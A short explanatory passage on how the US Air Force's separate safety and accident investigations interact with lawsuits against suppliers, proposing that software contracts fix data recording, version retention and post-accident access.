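The US Air Force normally runs two investigations after a serious accident. The safety investigation looks for ways to prevent similar accidents, and witnesses can speak in confidence because the service may not use their statements to discipline them. A separate accident investigation produces a public report. Federal law prevents courts from using the accident investigators' opinion about the cause as evidence, so a family suing a supplier has to prove the cause from the underlying records. If the supplier treats those records as trade secrets, the family may be unable to prove its case. The Air Force could reduce this problem by specifying in its software contracts which data the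 aircraft must record, how long the supplier must keep each version of the software, and who may examine the data and software after an accident.
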